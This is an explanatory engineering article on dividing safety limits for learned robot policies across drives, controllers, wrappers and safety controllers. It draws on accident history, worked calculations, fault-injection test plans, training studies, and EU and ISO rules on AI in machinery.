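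Heat builds up over minutes, so software has time to act well before a motor overheats. If only the drive monitors temperature, the limit acts late and abruptly. An overheated Dynamixel servo, for example, drops whatever it is holding. A wrapper that reads the temperature could have the arm put the object down while the servo is still 10 °C below its limit. The motor would still have to cool, but the arm wouldn't drop the object and the servo wouldn't need a reboot.

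### Stops that do the work of task limits

The servo that drops its load shows the opposite error, in which a limit meant for emergencies has to handle ordinary events. Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues avoided this on their UR3 by adding milder limits that took effect before the emergency stop. An average session had 34 or 45 collisions in 17 minutes of motion. If each had triggered the emergency stop, and a person had needed two minutes to restart the arm, the session would have included 68 to 90 minutes of waiting. The actual wait would have been shorter because the emergency stop has a higher threshold, but the arm would also have pressed harder before it stopped.

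Frequent stops also change how people respond to them. The operator in Tyler pressed the key to continue because her Therac-25 often stopped or delayed treatment, which until then had only been inconvenient. The screen displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals didn't explain. AECL later made such faults suspend the treatment, so the operator could no longer continue with a single key. A script that automatically clears every reflex on a Franka arm lets it continue after each stop, as the Therac-25 operator could, but with nobody there to notice that something is wrong.

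Raising the threshold of the reflex or the emergency stop would reduce halts but weaken the protection in a real emergency. If a stop triggers several times an hour, an engineer can instead add a limit in a higher layer, either the wrapper or the controller, that corrects the command and lets the task continue.

### Why accident reports can't give failure rates

To calculate how often a fault occurs, an engineer needs to know how many hours the machines ran without it, which accident reports seldom include. Smagin said that the injury in Moscow was the chess robot's first in 15 years, but calculating a rate would also require the number of games it played. Even a long record without accidents can mislead. The machine in Tyler treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident, and the next followed three weeks later. The bug had been present all along but caused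 a fault only when an operator typed quickly enough.

Faults that a lower layer catches rarely become public. The blown fuses in Chicago came to light only because a similar machine had killed people. According to heise, malfunctions during robot development usually stay out of the news because engineers prepare the test area so nobody gets hurt. Barrett's manual explains that a motor drive can keep applying its last torque when the control computer stalls, but nobody publishes a count of how often this happens. Public cases therefore overrepresent robots that perform in front of cameras.

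Injuries can also take months to become widely known. Humanoid makers at a 2026 trade show in Chicago said they didn't know of anyone seriously hurt by one of the robots, according to Mint. The girl in Xiangyang had lost four teeth in November 2025, but her case drew wide attention only in August 2026.

The stated causes are also uncertain, because they often come from people with a stake in the answer. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers couldn't make the switch fail. AECL then claimed that a new switch arrangement had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Four more patients received overdoses between December 1985 and January 1987. After the last of these, in Yakima, an FDA official wrote that the software fault behind it had probably caused the Hamilton accident too.

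## Dividing limits among the layers

A limit that prevents injury or damage should usually be enforced in the lowest layer that can measure the quantity it restricts. If enforcing a limit requires knowledge of the task, the limit should usually go in a higher layer, with a cruder limit in a lower layer as a backup.

The cap on motor current, which limits torque, belongs in the drive. A limit on tool speed, which depends on several joints, belongs in the real-time controller or a separate safety controller. A rule such as keeping a cup upright belongs in the policy wrapper. If the wrapper fails, the drink may spill, but the limits on torque and speed still apply.

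### Where the rule strains

Sometimes a low layer can measure a quantity but can't work out the right threshold. For Universal Robots' force limit, for instance, the safety system calculates the permitted torque and each joint enforces it. An engineer who splits a limit this way should also give the lower layer a fixed maximum that still applies if the calculation stops or gives a wrong result.

Limits in a low layer aren't always independent of the policy's program. A program that commands a moteus drive can lift several of the drive's limits with fields in the messages it sends. Under the rule, a limit that the policy's program can switch off counts as part of that program, wherever the code runs.

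Distance to a person is the hardest case because no motor, drive or joint sensor can measure it. A safety-rated laser scanner can send its signal straight to the safety controller, bypassing the policy, but it detects only what crosses its scanning plane. A camera with a neural network can recognise a hand reaching over the table, but it will miss some hands, and the lower layers cannot detect these misses.

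The lower layers can reduce the harm when the camera software misses a person. Suppose the safety controller limits the arm to 0.25 m/s unless the camera software reports that the area is clear. Each report permits 1 m/s for the next 100 ms. If the camera software crashes, the arm slows down. If it wrongly reports a clear area, the arm moves towards someone at 1 m/s, and an effective mass of 3 kg has 1.5 J of kinetic energy instead of the 0.09 J it would have at 0.25 m/s. The higher speed is therefore acceptable only if an impact at 1 m/s would be tolerable, or if a fence or scanner also keeps people away.

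### Nested thresholds

The lowest layer often reacts most crudely, such as by cutting the power. A milder limit with a tighter threshold can act first and let the task continue. Sambhus, Gokce and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Force Control*, used this arrangement to train a policy on real hardware for 21 hours, including 12 hours overnight with no operator present.

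Their machine was a series elastic actuator, a motor that drives its load through a spring. It swung a 0.3 m pendulum with a 22.6 kg weight at the end. The policy set the motor current 100 times a second, and its task was to make the actuator's force follow a slow wave with an amplitude of 50 N. These automatic limits protected the hardware:

| Limit | Threshold | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's current command | ±0.75 A | Software clips the command |
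| Supply current | ±1.5 A | Power supply caps the current |
| Learning boundary | ±0.25 rad | A constant current pushes the pendulum back towards the bottom of its swing |
| Emergency limits | ±0.35 rad or ±1,700 N | Low-level controller shuts off all motor commands |

There was also an emergency stop switch beside the machine, and an operator could watch by video and shut it down from a phone.

Crossing the learning boundary briefly interrupted the policy's control, while crossing an emergency limit would have ended the night's training. The system never reached the emergency limits, even though some training settings made the policy worse for more than six hours. The hardware could move violently. While Sambhus and colleagues were tuning a conventional controller, it sometimes drove the force above 1,500 N.

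The gap between two nested thresholds has to be wide enough for the milder limit to work. Here it is 0.1 rad. If we treat the weight as a point mass and ignore the actuator, gravity alone stops the pendulum within the gap if its speed ω at the learning boundary satisfies

ω² ≤ 2(g/l)(cos 0.25 − cos 0.35)

With l = 0.3 m, this gives about 1.4 rad/s. A faster pendulum would reach the emergency limit unless the opposing current slowed it enough.

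The gap also has to cover measurement errors. Vibration made the pendulum's angle sensor slip by up to 0.1 rad during a training run, as much as the whole gap. If the sensor reads 0.1 rad too low, the pendulum is actually at 0.35 rad when the learning boundary acts and at 0.45 rad when the emergency limit acts. Both boundaries depend on the same sensor, so the slip is a common-cause failure. The force and current limits still work because they don't use the angle, but neither keeps the pendulum within its range. Sambhus and colleagues give sensor slip as the reason an operator might need the remote shutoff.

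The policy adapted to the shifted angle and learned to follow the force as well as policies trained with little slip. An engineer who watched only the reward would not have noticed that both position limits were in the wrong place.

The motor had its own encoder, which the policy didn't use. Software could have caught the error by comparing that encoder's angle with the one the policy used, and stopped the machine if they differed by more than a set limit. The limit would have to allow for play in the gears and bending of the elastic beam that held the actuator.

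### A design for a 50 Hz policy

The following design applies the rule to a hypothetical arm with seven torque-controlled joints and a reach of 0.8 m. The arm moves cups and other light objects on a table. The policy outputs target angles at 50 Hz, and a controller in a separate process runs at 1 kHz. Each joint has one angle sensor on the motor, which the drive uses, and another on the link. A separate safety controller reads the link sensors through its own wiring and can trigger Safe Torque Off and the brakes.

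All the figures are illustrative, and a real arm would need its own risk assessment. The torque and joint-speed figures are for the first joint, which turns about a vertical axis and so doesn't have to hold the arm up against gravity. Reaction times exclude braking time.

| Limit | Layer | Threshold | Reaction time | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid output | Policy wrapper | Any NaN or infinity | Same policy step | Next valid output |
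| Tilt of a held cup | Policy wrapper | 15° | 20 ms | Automatic |
| No new policy output | Controller | 60 ms | 60 ms | Person restarts the task |
| Tool speed | Controller | 0.4 m/s | 1 ms | Automatic |
| Contact force at tool | Controller | 25 N | 2 ms | Automatic twice, then a person |
| Joint torque | Controller | 30 Nm | 1 ms | Automatic |
| Difference between angle sensors | Controller | 0.02 rad | 10 ms | Person recalibrates the joint |
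| Motor current | Drive | Equivalent of 40 Nm | 0.1 ms | Automatic |
| Joint speed | Drive | 0.7 rad/s | 1 ms | Person |
| Joint position | Drive | 0.05 rad before the end stop | 1 ms | Person |
| No message from controller | Drive | 10 ms | 10 ms | Explicit reset command |
| Tool speed | Safety controller | 0.6 m/s | 50 ms | Person |
| Person in scanner's field | Safety controller | 1.7 m beyond the arm's reach | 150 ms | Person outside the field |

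The force limits are nested. If the arm pushes sideways at full reach, the controller stops it at 25 N. If the force estimate is wrong, the torque clip limits the push to 30/0.8 = 37.5 N, and if the controller fails, the drive's current cap limits it to 50 N. Like Universal Robots' force limit, these figures don't apply to a hand caught closer to the shoulder, where the arm pushes harder.

The speed limits show why the rule favours the lowest layer. Suppose a fault makes the first joint apply 40 Nm, and the joint and everything it carries have an inertia of 1 kg·m². The joint gains 0.04 rad/s every millisecond. The drive reacts 1 ms after the joint passes 0.7 rad/s, so the speed peaks at 0.74 rad/s, or 0.59 m/s at the tool. If the drive's speed limit fails, the joint reaches the safety controller's threshold at 0.75 rad/s and accelerates for another 50 ms:

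0.75 + 40 × 0.05 = 2.75 rad/s

The tool is then moving at 2.2 m/s, more than three times the 0.6 m/s threshold. The safety controller is still necessary for two reasons. Several joints can each stay below 0.7 rad/s while their combined motion moves the tool faster than 0.6 m/s, and one firmware fault could disable both the drive's speed limit and its current limit.

The 0.05 rad margin before the end stop follows the same reasoning as the pendulum's gap. A joint moving at 0.7 rad/s and braking at 10 rad/s² turns 0.025 rad before it stops. The angle sensors can disagree by 0.02 rad before the controller reacts. Together these take up 0.045 rad of the margin. An undetected slip of 0.1 rad would let the joint hit the end stop at full speed.

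The scanner calculation concerns only the person's movement, because the robot arm's length limits how far it can reach. Detection and processing take 150 ms, and braking takes up to 300 ms. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.72 m in the maximum total of 450 ms. Adding 0.1 m for measurement error and 0.85 m for the person's outstretched arm, which a scanner near the floor can't detect, gives a distance of about 1.7 m.

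The resets separate ordinary events from faults. The arm carries on after a clipped torque because nothing needs attention, but a person has to fix a slipped sensor. Contact falls in between, and the count of two keeps a script from repeatedly clearing the stop and pressing on the same object.

### Injecting faults

A table of limits describes what should happen. To find out whether it does, an engineer has to cause each fault on purpose and check which layer reacts. A plan for this design, which includes the two tests that UniLabSim recommends, would be:

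| Fault | How to inject it | Layer that should react | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead policy | Kill the policy process in mid-motion | Controller | Arm begins to stop within 60 ms |
| Frozen neural network | Pause the network while another thread resends its last target | Controller | Same as above |
| NaN | Replace one target angle with NaN | Policy wrapper | Wrapper rejects the whole command |
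| Maximum torque | Request 87 Nm, first through a distant target angle and then as a feedforward torque | Controller | Joint receives no more than 30 Nm |
| Corrupted sensor | Add an error to one link angle | Controller | Arm stops once the error passes 0.02 rad |
| Dead controller | Halt the 1 kHz process | Drives | Watchdogs trip after 10 ms |

Both of the first two tests are needed to check how the controller handles a stopped policy, because a controller that counts messages instead of new outputs passes the first but fails the second.

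The test that corrupts the sensor reading also needs two versions. An error of 0.1 rad that appears within one millisecond looks like a speed of 100 rad/s, which almost any speed check will catch. A real slip may build up gradually, so the engineer should also add the error at 0.001 rad/s, which ought to stop the arm after 20 seconds, and confirm that the sensor comparison triggered the stop.

When a higher layer catches a fault, the test doesn't show whether the layers below would have caught it. If the wrapper rejects a NaN, for example, the engineer has to bypass the wrapper and send the NaN directly to the controller. Similarly, the engineer has to switch off the controller's torque clip to check that the drive limits the joint to 40 Nm. These tests remove protection, so the engineer should run them in an empty workspace, first with the motors unpowered and then with the drive's current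 cap lowered.

Each test should record the time from the fault to the reaction and the distance the arm travelled. Timing varies with the load on the computer and when the fault occurs, so the engineer should repeat the test at random moments while the policy is running at full load. Thirty successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of about 10%. The engineer should also repeat the whole plan after a software update, because an update can break a working limit, as one did to the moteus's timeout.

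### Training the policy within its limits

A policy that constantly runs into its limits will perform badly even if every limit works. He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, provide some evidence on how training affects this. They used two stages to train a Unitree G1 humanoid to stand up after a fall. In the first stage, they searched for any motion that worked, with only weak penalties for high torque and jerky movement. The resulting motion took less than a second. In the second stage, they slowed this motion eightfold and trained a new policy to follow it, with a penalty for breaking torque limits fifty times as large as in the first stage.

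They scored each policy's use of torque in simulation as

S = 1 − ½(m + f)

where m is the average torque as a fraction of each joint's limit, and f is the share of readings above 80% of the limit. These are the results for standing up from lying face up:

| Policy | Success | Jitter of commands (rad/s³) | Torque score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, designed for animated characters | 92.6% | 5.39 | 0.72 |
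| First stage only | 24.8% | 13.70 | 0.57 |
| Both stages | 95.3% | 0.56 | 0.93 |

The animation method succeeded nearly as often as the full one, but its commands were almost ten times as jerky, and the simulated robot kept jumping after it had stood up.

He and colleagues conclude that ignoring torque and control limits leads to policies that nobody can deploy. Their evidence comes from simulation, because the only policies they tried on the real robot had reasonable smoothness and safety scores. The animation method also differs from theirs in other ways besides how it treats limits. A good score doesn't guarantee success either, since a variant trained with a simplified model of the robot's body had a torque score of 0.92 but failed all five attempts on flat ground. The full method got the real robot up in 78.3% of trials on six surfaces, compared with 41.7% for the manufacturer's controller.

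Imposing every limit from the start didn't work either. In experiments by He and colleagues, a policy trained with the two stages combined into one never learned to stand up. Engineers may therefore have to let a policy explore freely in simulation, then tighten the limits before deploying it on the robot.

Penalties in training make violations rarer but don't prevent them, so a run-time limit is still needed. But that limit can't make up for a policy that keeps hitting it. Muraccioli and colleagues' simulated humanoid, for example, still fell in every trial with the filter on. In the design above, an engineer could penalise torques over 25 Nm during training and leave the controller's clip at 30 Nm. The clip should then rarely act, and frequent clipping would be a reason to investigate, as the blown fuses on the Therac-20 should have been.

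### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will legally require manufacturers to follow parts of this division from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive.

The regulation has specific rules for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. A policy that keeps learning on the robot clearly fits this description, but it is less clear whether a policy whose weights the manufacturer fixes before sale does. A system covered by these rules must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Where software performs a safety function, the system must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

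Other requirements apply to all control systems, whether or not they learn. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. Held and colleagues' method raises the torque limit as the policy improves, so under these requirements it would need a fixed upper limit that is safe whatever the policy does.

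Several of the regulation's rules correspond to rows in the two tables above. Losing power or the network connection must not create a hazard. Releasing an emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one. Users must be able to test the safety functions where applicable. The emergency stop must back up other protection, not replace it. Manufacturers must remove hazards through design before they add protective devices. For a robot arm, that means considering a smaller motor or a lighter link before a software limit.

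According to a summary by the European Parliament, a third party must also assess safety components whose self-evolving behaviour relies on machine learning, and machinery with such systems built in. On that wording, a policy that only performs the task is outside this category if conventional functions keep it safe. A neural network that detects people and triggers the stop would be included if its behaviour counts as self-evolving.

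In July 2026 the European Union amended the Machinery Regulation through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that simplifies several AI rules. The amendment removes machinery from the list of products to which the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems would have applied directly. It also instructs the European Commission to write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) states that the regulation is now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The Northern Ireland Assembly published a note confirming that the regulation's start date hasn't changed.

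Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the wait until August 2028 a "two-year limbo" and objects that the technical standards manufacturers can use in the meantime are not law. The wait does leave a gap where the Commission has yet to write requirements, but it doesn't affect the rules on movement space, correction, settings and records, which apply from January 2027.

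### Supervisors that don't use AI

In most of the design's lower layers, conventional software or circuits supervise a learned policy. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers this arrangement, in which non-AI safety functions keep AI-controlled equipment safe. It also covers AI used inside a safety function and AI used to design one. The technical report offers guidance and sets no requirements.

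ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, now in preparation, will include requirements for using a non-AI safety function to ensure the safety of a system that uses AI, according to the planned scope in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Engineers are to apply it together with existing functional-safety standards, so it won't replace the Performance Levels of ISO 13849-1. A companion part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

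A non-AI supervisor doesn't need to predict the policy's next output. The speed check in the example works the same way whether the network is trained, random or frozen, so engineers can retrain the policy without recertifying the check, provided the arm, its tool and its surroundings stay the same. However, a non-AI supervisor can supervise only what conventional sensors measure. A scanner can stop the arm when someone's legs cross a line on the floor, but recognising a hand among the cups on the table takes a learned detector, and relying on that detector to prevent injury makes AI part of the safety function again.
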